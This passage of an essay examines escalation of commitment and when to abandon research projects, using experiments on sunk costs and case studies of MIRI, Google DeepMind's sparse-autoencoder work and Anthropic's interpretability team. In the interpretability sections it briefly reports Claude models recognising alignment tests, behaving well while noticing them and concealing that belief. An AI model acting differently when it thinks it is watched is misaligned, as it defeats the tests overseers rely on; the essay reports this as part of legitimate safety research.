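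Colleagues' approval can be evidence too, depending on how they formed their opinions. Suppose three colleagues like the detector, and a colleague who judges independently is twice as likely to approve of a project that will succeed as of one that will fail. If all three studied the scores independently, their approval should raise the detector's chance of success from 29% to 76%. If two of them are only repeating the third, it should rise to 44%. If all three are being polite and would have approved anyway, it should stay at 29%. A large, close and friendly network provides plenty of approval, but much of it may be repetition or politeness.

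### Whether people trust those who persist

In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) asked whether observers reward escalation. They ran three preregistered experiments, recruiting 3,888 people and analyzing the 2,620 who passed comprehension checks. Including everyone did not change the conclusions.

In the first experiment, 429 Americans read a story much like the one about the radar plane, in which a chief executive either finishes an inferior product or cuts the company's losses. They rated the executive who finished it higher on integrity (d = 0.41) and benevolence (d = 0.40). The difference in perceived ability was smaller (d = 0.18) and could be due to chance. Participants also expected the persistent executive to be funnier (d = 0.29), so part of the effect may be general liking.

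The second experiment used real money. Each of 602 people received a small sum and could send any share of it to a partner, who would receive three times that amount and could return some of it. Participants were told whether the partner had chosen to finish the product in the same story. The partners did not exist, and the researchers had assigned their choices at random. People sent 60% of their money to partners who had persisted and 47% to those who had stopped, which is 29% more when calculated from the unrounded figures.

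In the third experiment, 1,589 people took the partner's role. Those who chose to finish the product returned 35% of the tripled money and those who stopped returned 31%, a relative difference of 15% before rounding. Someone who sent a dollar would get back an average of about $1.05 from people who finished and $0.93 from people who stopped. But the two groups overlapped heavily (d = 0.19), so persistence is a poor guide to whether a particular person is trustworthy.

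The story also ends before anyone learns how the product did. Observers might withdraw their trust if the product failed, particularly if they had funded it.

*Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, a doctoral dissertation (Umphres, 2020), reports related experiments with 2,754 American adults. Participants rated people who continued after an earlier investment as more competent, warm and confident than people who stopped. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. Observers therefore seem to reward consistency with past spending, since a general liking for bold decisions would have favoured investing in both cases.

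If people persist to win trust, they should persist more when others are watching. Dorison and colleagues tested this in their third experiment by telling some participants that their partner would see their choice. This made no detectable difference. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed other people's standards so thoroughly that they follow them even in private. In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sleesman and colleagues also found that public evaluation had little effect on escalation.

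Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues found in *Pride before the fall* that overconfident people escalated more than others when their decisions were public, but not when they were private. They also linked overconfidence to greater sensitivity about reputation.

### What stopping reveals about ability

In 1989 the accounting scholars Chandra Kanodia, Robert Bushman and John Dickhaut proposed an economic explanation of escalation that does not assume bias. In their account, a manager knows things about a project that her employer does not. If she stops, the employer can infer that she has had bad news and may have been wrong to choose the project. Continuing hides the bad news, so it can be rational for her even when it wastes the employer's money.

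Suppose half of all researchers are good at choosing projects and half are worse at it. After 18 months, 20% of the first group's projects are in trouble, compared with 60% of the second group's. A researcher whose project is in trouble, with a 0.2 chance of success, is about to apply for a job. The employer can see whether she has stopped the project, but not how it is going.

If everyone with a troubled project stops, someone who stops has a 25% chance of being a good chooser (0.1 divided by 0.1 + 0.3), and someone who continues has a 67% chance. Suppose the employer's opinion of a researcher is worth 20 units to her times her probability of being a good chooser. As in the detector example, success is worth 40 units and switching is worth 12, and she values the work itself as much as the field does.

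| Her choice | Value of the work | Value of her reputation | Total for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| Continue, if the employer thinks troubled projects always stop | 8 | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Continue, if the employer knows that troubled projects continue too | 8 | 10 | 18 |

The last row shows why the problem can persist even when nobody is fooled. An employer who knows that everyone continues learns nothing from seeing the researcher continue, and puts her chance of being a good chooser at the average, 50%. But stopping would still reveal that her project was in trouble and lower the employer's estimate to 25%. She gains one unit by continuing, while the field gets 8 units of work instead of 12.

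The problem would disappear if the employer already knew how the project was going, since stopping would reveal nothing new, or if people who choose projects well ran into trouble as often as those who choose badly. The argument is therefore strongest where outsiders cannot easily see a project's progress and tend to blame failure on the person who chose it.

Experimental support for this account is mixed. Umphres found that observers thought people who continued were more competent, as the account requires. In the first experiment by Dorison and colleagues, however, stopping damaged perceived integrity and benevolence more than perceived ability. A researcher who ends a project may worry about seeming incompetent when she is at greater risk of seeming unreliable.

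Researchers can also benefit professionally from stopping too early. Suppose the detector's odds are 0.40, so that continuing is worth an expected 16 units, but one of its researchers must apply for jobs in six months. The other project would give her a finished paper by then, worth 6 units to her. Switching is worth an expected 12 units to the field but 18 to her, so she leaves, and the field loses an expected 4 units. Short contracts and the need to publish quickly could make this mistake common, though none of these experiments measured it.

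### Who pays when a project continues

Companies sometimes persist at their own expense in ways that may help other people. In *Excess Commitment in R&D*, Guenzel and Liu (2023) studied how pharmaceutical companies decide whether to move a drug to the next phase of clinical trials. An unexpectedly long trial, or one that exchange-rate changes made more expensive than planned, made companies significantly more likely to advance the drug.

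This is unusually good evidence of escalation with real stakes, because exchange rates move independently of whether a drug works. Delays are harder to interpret because problems with a drug can also slow its trial, although Guenzel and Liu tried to isolate unexpected delays.

They add that these distorted decisions may in some ways benefit consumers. A patient can gain from a drug that was a poor investment for the company that developed it. Research projects can also benefit outsiders. If the detector fails but its test questions help three other teams, finishing it may be good for the field even if the pair regret it. Before using that benefit as a reason to continue, the pair would need to compare it with what other teams would gain from their next project.

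### What it costs scientists to move

Researchers face a penalty for changing direction even when colleagues are supportive. In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues tried to measure this penalty by examining what happened when people moved away from their earlier work. They analysed about 26 million scientific papers published between 1970 and 2020 and more than a million US patents.

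For papers, they measured the size of a pivot by comparing the journals that a new paper cites with those the same author cited in the previous few years. They counted the citations to each journal in both sets and calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts, which is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the lists have no journals in common. The size of the pivot is 1 minus the similarity.

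Suppose a researcher's earlier work cites journal A eight times and journal B six times, and her next paper cites A six times and B eight times. The similarity is (8 × 6 + 6 × 8)/(10 × 10), or 0.96, where each 10 is the square root of the sum of the squared citation counts. The pivot is 1 − 0.96, or 0.04. If the next paper's eight citations to B went instead to a journal she had never cited, the pivot would be 0.52.

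Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. The penalty appeared across nearly all fields and at every career stage, and it grew over the five decades. Work that involved large pivots was also less likely to get published.

This comparison cannot by itself show that pivoting reduces impact, because scientists whose work is going badly have more reason to move, and their next papers might have done poorly in any field. Hill and colleagues addressed this by studying scientists who were pushed out of an area when papers they had built on were retracted, and others who were drawn into COVID-19 research when the pandemic began. In both groups, the further scientists moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new papers tended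 to have.

These tests strengthen the causal claim but do not settle it. A retraction both undermines a scientist's existing work and pushes her toward other topics, and either effect could lower the impact of her next work. Scientists also chose how far to move when the pandemic began, and those who moved furthest may have differed from the rest.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier version of the research praises its data and broad applicability, but argues that it did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough. The reviewer suggests that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the results, and questions the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. The timing of rewards could matter a lot to someone deciding whether to move, since the first paper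 after a pivot may do badly even if later ones do well.

Citations are also an imperfect measure of value to a field. A scientist who moves to a neglected question may get few citations, though her work there could be more useful than another paper in a crowded area.

The most important limitation for someone whose project is failing is that the 7.4% describes papers that people finished and published close to their earlier work. If the detector cannot get past 75%, its researchers would not get those odds by staying with it. They need to compare a new project with the remainder of a bad one. If they already allowed for their inexperience when they valued the other project at 12 units, they should not subtract a pivot penalty as well.

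How far a researcher moves matters more than whether they move. Another project on false answers would probably draw on much of the same literature, so it would barely register as a pivot on this measure. A move from language models to immunology would be a large pivot. The results are a reason to prefer alternatives that use what a researcher already knows, but a weak reason to stay with a particular failing project.

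### Rejected applicants and coin tosses

Two other studies suggest that setbacks and changes of direction may be less harmful. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019), by Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, compared 561 junior scientists who had narrowly won a major grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who had narrowly missed one. Because both groups scored close to the cut-off, they should have been similar before the decision.

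Narrowly missing an NIH grant raised applicants' chance of permanently leaving the NIH system by more than ten percentage points. But those who stayed did better than the applicants who won grants, with about 16% of their later papers becoming highly cited, compared with about 13% for the winners.

Rejection may have driven out the weakest scientists and so raised the average of those who remained, which could explain some of the difference but probably not all of it. Suppose everyone publishes the same number of papers, 13.3% of which are hits, and a tenth of the scientists then leave, none of whom would ever have had a hit. The average among the rest would rise only to 14.8%. To account for such attrition, Wang and colleagues removed weak performers from the winning group, and the near misses still did better. They also found that moves to new institutions or topics did not fully explain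 the gap.

Rejection still hurt applicants in other ways. In a 2018 study of early-career grants in the Netherlands, Thijs Bol and colleagues found that applicants who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research funding over the next eight years as those who narrowly missed out. This was partly because those who missed out applied for fewer grants afterwards.

Neither study compares people who changed direction with people who did not. A scientist who lost a grant may have found other funding for the same idea, improved it or dropped it. The results are better evidence against giving up a research career after one rejection than for or against ending a project. They also suggest that researchers and their employers should be careful about judging someone's ability by a single failure.

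The economist Steven Levitt studied change more directly in *Heads or Tails*, which he circulated in 2016 and published in 2021. He set up a website where people who could not make a decision could toss a virtual coin. They tossed it more than 20,000 times, on questions such as whether to quit a job or end a relationship. Two and six months later, Levitt asked them what they had done and how happy they were.

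Among people facing important decisions, those who made a change were happier than those who did not. That alone doesn't show that the change made them happier, because people may be more likely to change when they have good alternatives. The coin toss solves this problem because chance alone decided who got heads, which meant making a change. People who got heads were much more likely to change, and they were also happier six months later.

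Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of people who flipped heads made the change and 35% of those who flipped tails did. If the heads group ended up half a point happier on average, and the coin affected happiness only by changing decisions, the whole difference must come from the extra 25% who changed. Their changes would have added two points each, on average.

Levitt's volunteers were willing to use a coin toss to help them decide, so they must have been close to indifferent. The result therefore applies to people who are undecided, and it suggests that many of them are too cautious about change. The volunteers also chose to take part, reported their own happiness and did not all answer the later surveys. Levitt measured how people felt about their lives, so the study cannot show whether a scientist who switches projects does more useful work.

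These results are compatible. A scientist could publish less influential papers after a large pivot and still be happier, or recover well from a setback by staying in her area. Together, the results make a reasonable case that a researcher who is undecided between a stalled project and a nearby alternative should lean towards the alternative. The case is much weaker for a distant move, because the pivot penalty is larger, and it does not apply to a researcher with good evidence that her project will work.

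### A small field with a mission

None of these studies sampled AI alignment researchers, so what follows is inference. Alignment is a small field, and the same few people may review a researcher's work, fund it and consider hiring her. According to Domurath and colleagues, close ties and approving feedback strengthen the pull of past success, while a small network weakens it. The net effect in alignment could therefore be to strengthen or weaken that pull.

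The small size of a field also affects what others can infer from a decision to stop. If most of the people who matter to the detector's researchers have already seen its scores, they will learn nothing new about the project from the decision. But if the researchers have kept their results private, news that they stopped may reach every possible employer within weeks.

Grants can matter more than reputation. If the pair's funder will pay only for the detector and would take back the money for the last 12 person-months, they have no alternative project and would continue however low the chance of success, though the funder might have used the money better elsewhere. If they could apply for a new grant but the application would take three person-months, switching would be worth 9 units instead of 12, and their threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.225. If the funder let them redirect the money,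 the threshold would stay at 0.30.

Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* illustrates this difference through interviews with 21 biomedical researchers. They commonly changed direction between winning a grant and publishing the results. Many could do so because their funding gave them some protected space, and the funder's attitude mattered as well as the formal terms. One researcher compared some funders to trains, which can reach only a fixed destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Institutions sometimes forced a change too, as when they moved malaria researchers to work on COVID-19.

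Interviews with 21 people cannot show how much flexible funding improves decisions. Coburn proposes an experiment comparing it with traditional funding. In alignment, such an experiment would need to record good projects abandoned as well as bad ones continued, since freedom to move makes it easier to leave both good and bad projects.

Colleagues who care about a shared mission could encourage a researcher either to continue a project or to stop. They may see someone who leaves a project as less committed to the cause, and the 2012 meta-analysis linked a strong group identity to more escalation. But unlike the observers who judged an imaginary executive, they have a stake in whether the work succeeds, which gives them a reason to respect a colleague who stops in time.

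The researcher's concern for the mission can also help. In the reputation example, she continued a project with a 0.2 chance of success because continuing was worth 18 units to her and stopping was worth 17. If she cared twice as much about the value of the work, stopping would be worth 29 and continuing 26, so she would stop. This works only if she accepts that the chance is 0.2. If caring about the mission makes her believe that it is 0.4, continuing will seem worth 42, and she will continue.

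## How alignment projects have been continued and dropped

A few alignment groups have publicly explained why they gave up an approach after years of work. Unlike most participants in escalation experiments, they had chosen the work themselves, and their reputations depended on it. All of them eventually cut back, so their accounts are most useful for learning what delayed the decision and what prompted it.

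### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, is one of the oldest organisations working on alignment. In 2017 it began a research push, most of it private, to find a basis for AI that would be easier to align than gradient descent. Developers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small automatic adjustments to a neural network until it performs well.

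MIRI's leaders stopped treating this research as their main project in December 2020. In *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), the executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory.

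A year earlier, MIRI had called its progress steady but its concrete results disappointing. It was also planning to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. Expanding a project after disappointing results looks like escalation, but Bowen would probably have called it a dilemma. Whether it was a mistake depends on how bad the results were, which outsiders cannot check because most of the work is private. Three years is also a short time to replace the foundations of a field.

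Self-justification does not explain the ending well, because the people who had chosen the project gave it up themselves. In their statement they mentioned no new manager or outside review. They did report that many of the researchers moved to rural areas during the pandemic and lived together in small groups, which MIRI thought had led to quicker feedback and more changes of direction.

MIRI's funding may have made it easier to stop. That year it had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research, and $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It decided not to hold a formal fundraiser until its plans were more solid. An organisation that had to promise donors a particular result would have found that harder.

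Soares's main argument for stopping was that the work was going too slowly to be finished before somebody built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. A deadline like this can justify leaving a project that would eventually succeed, but only if the alternative is faster. Suppose the false-answer detector has an even chance of being finished too late to matter. Continuing is then worth 20p instead of 40p. If the other project would certainly be done in time, it is still worth 12 units and the threshold doubles to 0.60. If it is just as likely to be late, it is worth 6 units and the threshold stays at 0.30.

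MIRI had no faster project to switch to. Its leaders were pessimistic about most other alignment proposals and said they were still searching for a plan. They were therefore betting that they would find something better, and such a bet is much harder to value than a known alternative. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the old work, and others explored new ideas.

The search did not lead to another research push of the same kind, and in its 2024 strategy update MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI also warns in the update against building old beliefs into its identity, and says it should drop a strategy that turns out to be wrong and move on.

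In a comment on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a MIRI employee called a research push from 2020 and 2021 the right bet, even though it had produced essentially nothing. The push was probably the last stage of the same effort. The employee may be right, since a project with a 20% chance of a very large benefit may be worth starting even though it will usually fail. But someone defending an earlier decision would say the same thing, and without a forecast from 2017 nobody can tell whether the employee is doing that.

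### Sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind

The next case has better evidence, because the researchers published their test results. Neel Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind that works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate neural network that describes the numbers inside a language model as a combination of a few "features" from a long list, then tries to rebuild the original numbers from that description. Researchers hoped each feature would correspond to something a person could recognise, so that the features would show what the model was representing.

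In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from that team, reported a practical test in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared detectors that used SAE features with a linear probe, a simple detector that multiplies each of the model's internal numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar requests. A detector that used a single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 features could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

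A month earlier, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) had tested SAE-based detectors on 113 datasets. The SAEs gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, even in conditions where they might have been expected to help, such as scarce or mislabelled data.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how easily the researchers behind that study could have concluded the opposite. They repeatedly got promising results for SAEs that disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong competing method, and they admit that they "really wanted SAEs to win". Similarly, the detector's rise from 51% to 73.5% would look much less like progress if somebody got 75% in an afternoon with a simpler method.

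Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give SAE research a lower priority, though they did not call SAEs useless. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* later explained that SAEs had not seemed useful enough to justify how much the field was investing in them. The forward-looking rule requires this comparison, which also left room for some SAE work to continue. In December 2025, DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a new collection of SAEs and related tools for its open models.

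The decision came about 17 months after Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* drew many people to the method in October 2023. Nanda's team thinks it could have learned faster. For the first six months, it learned little about whether SAEs would do what it hoped, and mainly measured how accurately an SAE could rebuild the model's numbers from a given number of features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would make an SAE useful, and a perfect one was unrealistic.

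Later evidence supports this complaint about the measure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features. The SAEs recovered only 9% of those features, although they reconstructed the data fairly well. A team tracking only the reconstruction score would have thought it was close to success.

Ambiguous feedback and the apparent nearness of the goal therefore seem to explain the delay better than sunk costs do. The researchers also had a motive to believe in SAEs, since they admitted wanting them to win. But some of the people with the most invested in the method ran the tests that counted against it and published the results. Identifying with the method may have made them slower to doubt it, but they did doubt it once they had a measure with a clear meaning.

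In early December 2025 the team announced a larger change. It would no longer aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, and would choose problems that mattered for safety and could be tested on current models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) illustrates the reasons with Anthropic's work on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had behaved perfectly in some existing alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed this recognition by altering the model's internal numbers, and it then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Comparing a single pair of prompts gave the best alteration, and SAEs did no better. The Google DeepMind team says that a year earlier it would have expected SAEs to make this kind of task easier.

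### Anthropic's retreat from complete explanations

Anthropic continued with the larger ambition for another year. Its researchers had set out that ambition in a 2021 paper, which testingthewaters (2026) quotes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*. They compared their aim to a programmer recovering readable source code from a compiled program, and hoped this might even let people anticipate safety problems in models that did not exist yet.

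In April 2025, a month after DeepMind cut back its SAE research, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was doubling down on interpretability. He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Increasing the commitment after DeepMind's disappointing results was not necessarily escalation in the sunk-cost sense, because detecting problems does not require a complete explanation of a network, and SAEs were only one of the available methods.

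The team's own research kept running into difficulties with the complete version. Turner, Wu and Batson, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), still described reading a network like a program as an ambitious hope. They explain that even a perfect list of features might not be enough. A model has to squeeze the connections between many features through a limited space, so features can seem to be connected when the connection is useless or even harmful. They studied this in a one-layer model, far smaller than any commercial system.

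Meanwhile, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) presented an improved alternative, a method that turns a model's internal numbers into ordinary sentences. One copy of the model describes the numbers, a second tries to rebuild them from the description, and both are trained to make the rebuilding more accurate. This is again a rebuilding score, but the researchers also tested the method on finding hidden faults in a deliberately misaligned model, where it outperformed the alternatives. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. Subhash Kantamneni, one of the lead researchers, had worked on the disappointing SAE study the year before, so at least one person moved successfully to a neighbouring problem after a negative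 result.

On 3 December 2026, about five years after the 2021 paper, Anthropic announced that its interpretability team had changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had historically aimed to understand neural networks fully, but over the previous year had moved substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team still does some basic science. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate internal activity into text, but does not consider these tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

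Complete explanations had proved difficult, but most of the reasons Lindsey gives are about the growing value of other work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can catch less by reading it. Anthropic's models had also been involved in security incidents, and somebody needed to find out why.

Under the forward-looking rule, a better alternative justifies stopping a project even if nothing has gone wrong with it. If a team leaves for that reason, it does not follow that the team should have left earlier.

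Citing changed circumstances is also comfortable, because it lets people stop a project without admitting a mistake. Anthropic's statement could reflect a sensible response to new problems, a polite way to end a disappointing project, or some of both, so it is weak evidence about self-justification. MIRI's statement is more informative, because MIRI admitted failure and left open the possibility that the researchers were to blame.

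### Too late, too early or the wrong thing to drop

Some critics think these groups should have moved sooner. In the discussion under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter thanked Nanda for changing direction publicly, since most people do it quietly, but called the disappointing outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter blamed a culture of hero worship for the long dominance of one approach. In 2021, the commenter had already left interpretability out of a list of research priorities because of the same doubts, so the criticism was not only hindsight. Another commenter praised MIRI for changing its strategy in response to evidence but thought it had done so too slowly.

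An early forecast deserves more credit than a late one, but a single correct prediction is weak evidence of a critic's judgment. Most ambitious research fails, so a critic who doubts every ambitious project will usually be right. Judging whether this failure was foreseeable would require knowing how often the same critic had doubted projects that later worked.

Another objection is that DeepMind tested SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs may be poor at acting on known concepts but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. Harmful intent is a known concept, so researchers can collect examples of it and train a probe to detect it. Google DeepMind largely agrees, and its team credits SAEs with unexpected findings, such as that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing. The two groups therefore disagree about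 how much effort this kind of discovery deserves, which cannot be determined from the failed tests.

The startup Goodfire has made the most direct case that researchers lost hope too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field went wrong before it adopted SAEs. Researchers had found neurons, the individual units of a network, that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks tangle concepts together, and turned to methods like SAEs to untangle them. Cammarata once found this evidence convincing, but he now blames much of the tangle on the design of the early network they were studying. Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99–100% after ordinary design improvements that didn't change its size or training data.

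If he is right, dropping SAEs was sensible, but giving up on complete explanations was premature. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published supporting evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* in November 2026, about three weeks before Anthropic's announcement. They report that neurons in language models have limited activity, can be described briefly and behave predictably. For example, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model increased its prediction error by only 2.9%.

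These results are promising, but describing most neurons is easier than explaining how all of them work together. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows how well the techniques work on models with secret designs, though some of the work probably carries over. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in how well the techniques work. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis.

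AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to the reasoning of Nanda's team in his reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that people who choose research for its foreseeable impact will miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. He added that "everyone sure seems to have given up", and that people who give up don't feel that they are doing so. He later clarified that he meant giving up on the most fundamental questions, and that this complaint was mainly about other parts of AI safety.

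Newton and Darwin are examples of curiosity that led to discoveries. Like the story of Edison's light bulb, they can't be used to tell how many curious people found nothing. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research may lead to the biggest discoveries and wants part of the field to continue with it. But the team thinks too many interpretability researchers already do undirected research because they enjoy it, and that they persist too long more often than they stop too soon. It offers no data for that last claim.

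Rohin Shah, who also works at DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Their disagreement is partly about what alignment requires. Abandoning the search for a complete theory does little harm if a collection of partial methods can greatly reduce the danger from AI, but it could be a disaster if only a deep theory can make AI reliably safe, however little progress the theory has made recently.

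### The charge that the field avoids hard problems

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, had made a broader version of Ngo's complaint in December 2024. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem* compares the field to a man who searches for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Wentworth thinks most alignment researchers work on problems that are easy to make progress on, even when solving them would do little to prevent a catastrophe. He thinks the cause is partly psychological, because researchers flinch when they run into the hard part of the problem and switch to something more manageable.

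Abandoning hard projects too readily is the opposite of escalation, and it could do just as much harm. Suppose a hard project has a 5% chance of producing 400 units of value, while an easy one reliably produces 12. The hard project is worth 20 units on average, so people should choose it. But if 100 teams try each kind, about 95 of those on hard projects will have nothing to show. If funders renew only the teams with results, they will keep all 100 teams on easy projects and about five on hard ones. The field will drift towards easy problems even if no individual researcher shies away from hard ones.

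Google DeepMind and Anthropic both moved towards work with quicker and clearer feedback, as Wentworth would have predicted. MIRI fits the pattern less well, since it moved mainly into policy and communication, and persuading governments to restrict AI is not an easy problem. Some critics might suspect that a company's researchers move to practical work because their employer wants it. Google DeepMind anticipates this suspicion and denies it, saying that its team has a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals.

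A team that leaves a hard project for a more tractable one has not necessarily made a mistake, since it may have correctly judged the hard project to be hopeless. Wentworth's charge holds only if the hard problem was still the better choice, and his essay mostly assumes that the field is working on the wrong things. Readers who share Shah's view of alignment have little reason to accept that assumption.

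Wentworth and Nanda's team may also both be right, because researchers can spend too long on a method and too little time on the problem it was supposed to solve. Google DeepMind recommends briefly trying one approach to a difficult problem and, if it fails, trying another approach to the same problem. A researcher who left SAEs for a different way of reading a model's internal activity would be following that advice, but one who concluded that nobody needs to understand models would be open to Wentworth's criticism.

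A researcher can persist too long with a method and also quit a problem too soon. She might spend four years on a method that stopped improving after one, then give up on the whole problem in disappointment just as a better method appears. The number of years she stayed would not show whether she had made either mistake.

### Why escalation is hard to diagnose in alignment

Most studies of escalation look at projects where failure is easy to define, such as a product that loses money or a drug that does not work. Alignment researchers often disagree about what success would look like, especially because many methods are meant for future models that nobody can test yet. A method can do well on today's models and fail on more capable ones, or the reverse. A researcher who continues after a bad result may be ignoring evidence, or may reasonably think the test was a poor guide to what matters.

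Sunk-cost reasoning is harder to diagnose if powerful AI may arrive within a few years. Researchers then have good reason to drop slow projects that are going well, and they may never find out whether a dropped project would have succeeded.

Rapid progress in AI can also change whether an old project is worth continuing. Goodfire's researchers use AI agents to run interpretability experiments on a scale that people could not manage by hand. Suppose agents reduced the work left on the detector from 12 person-months to three, while the other project still produced one unit a month. The threshold would fall from 0.30 to 0.075, and it might be worth restarting a project that was rightly stopped last year. If the agents also made the other project four times faster, the three months would again be worth 12 units and the threshold would stay at 0.30. A decision to stop can therefore be correct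 at the time and look foolish two years later, or the reverse.

Published accounts come mostly from people who stopped. Suppose 40 teams have failing projects, and 10 stop while 30 continue. Eight of the teams that stop write about it, and so does one of the teams that continue. Eight of the nine published accounts will then describe a team that accepted the evidence and stopped, although three-quarters of the teams continued. The three cases here have this bias. They cannot show how common escalation is, and the groups worst at stopping are the least likely to appear in them.

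These groups also risked unusually little by stopping, because they had money and well-known leaders, and most of their researchers could take up other work without leaving. Judging by the experience of biomedical researchers, people with less flexible funding lose more when they change direction. A doctoral student whose thesis depended on SAEs might have continued despite the same evidence that led DeepMind to cut back.

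Quitting also looks better in hindsight than it should, because people rarely find out how the abandoned project would have turned out. If the team's next project goes well, the decision looks wise, even if the old project would have gone better. If the next project goes badly, the team can still say the old one was hopeless. People who persist and fail can't defend their decision this way, because everyone can see the result.

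The accounts come from people explaining their own decisions, sometimes years later. MIRI and Google DeepMind deserve credit for describing their mistakes, but people who explain their decisions publicly can't be sure they have identified every motive. A researcher who continued a project for six extra months to protect her reputation may sincerely remember that she was looking for better evidence.

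### Data that could settle it

To find out which mistake is more common, somebody would have to collect forecasts before the results were known. Funders could ask the researchers on every alignment project they support to record what they hope to achieve, how likely they are to succeed, what the remaining work will cost and what they would do instead. The researchers and a few independent assessors would then update their estimates at regular intervals. The records would need to include projects that continue quietly as well as those that end.

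If self-justification is common, bad results should change founders' estimates less than assessors', as in the detector example, and later results should show that the assessors were closer to the truth. If completion effects are common, people should approve extensions near the end of a project at lower odds of success than the remaining cost justifies. If Wentworth's charge is right, researchers should leave hard problems even when their own forecasts favour staying, and other people should sometimes pick up the abandoned projects and succeed.

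Forecasts alone would not show what an abandoned project could have achieved. A funder could learn more by randomly choosing which borderline projects get another year and having the other teams move to their best alternative. Comparing the value of the two groups' work would show whether teams in that position do better to continue or stop. Assessors could judge the work without knowing which teams had been extended, but they would still have to agree on what counts as valuable.

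Such an experiment would need to be large. Suppose a funder extended 100 of 200 borderline projects and 30 of those 100 succeeded. The true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 21% to 39%, which would rule out a rate of 15% but not one of 25%. Alignment may not have 200 comparable borderline projects at any one time.

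## Stopping rules and budgets set in advance

The usual advice to researchers is to decide in advance what would make them stop a project, and then keep to that decision. A stopping rule is a condition, fixed in advance, for ending or reviewing a project. The condition can be a result, a date or an amount of spending. A limit on spending is usually called a budget.

Such a rule can be valuable even to people with no bias. With a conclusive test after four more person-months, the pair would need only a 0.125 chance of success to justify continuing the false-answer detector, instead of 0.30, so with a 0.29 chance they should continue.

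This works only if they obey the rule. If they would carry on after a failed test, they should stop today. The two best-known experiments on whether people keep to such rules seem to have conflicting results.

### Targets that worked and rules that did not

Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared several techniques for making people more responsive to evidence that a course of action was failing. One of the three most effective was to set minimum targets and agree that missing them would lead to a change of policy. The other two were to make bad outcomes less threatening and to judge people on how they made the decision instead of how it turned out.

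Each technique acts on a different cause. A target leaves less room for interpretation. A score of 73.5% can look like a slow start or a failure, but it is harder to call it a slow start if the pair wrote down a year earlier that they would stop if the score was under 80%.

Making failure less threatening reduces the need for self-justification. When admitting failure felt as bad as losing 8 units, the pair's threshold fell to 0.25. If their funder treated a well-run failure as normal, and admitting it felt only as bad as losing 2 units, the threshold would be 0.29, close to the correct 0.30.

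The support for all three is thin. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists one attempt to replicate the study, which tested the way of judging people. That attempt failed. It lists no attempt to replicate the result about minimum targets, so the most encouraging evidence for stopping rules comes from a single 1992 experiment.

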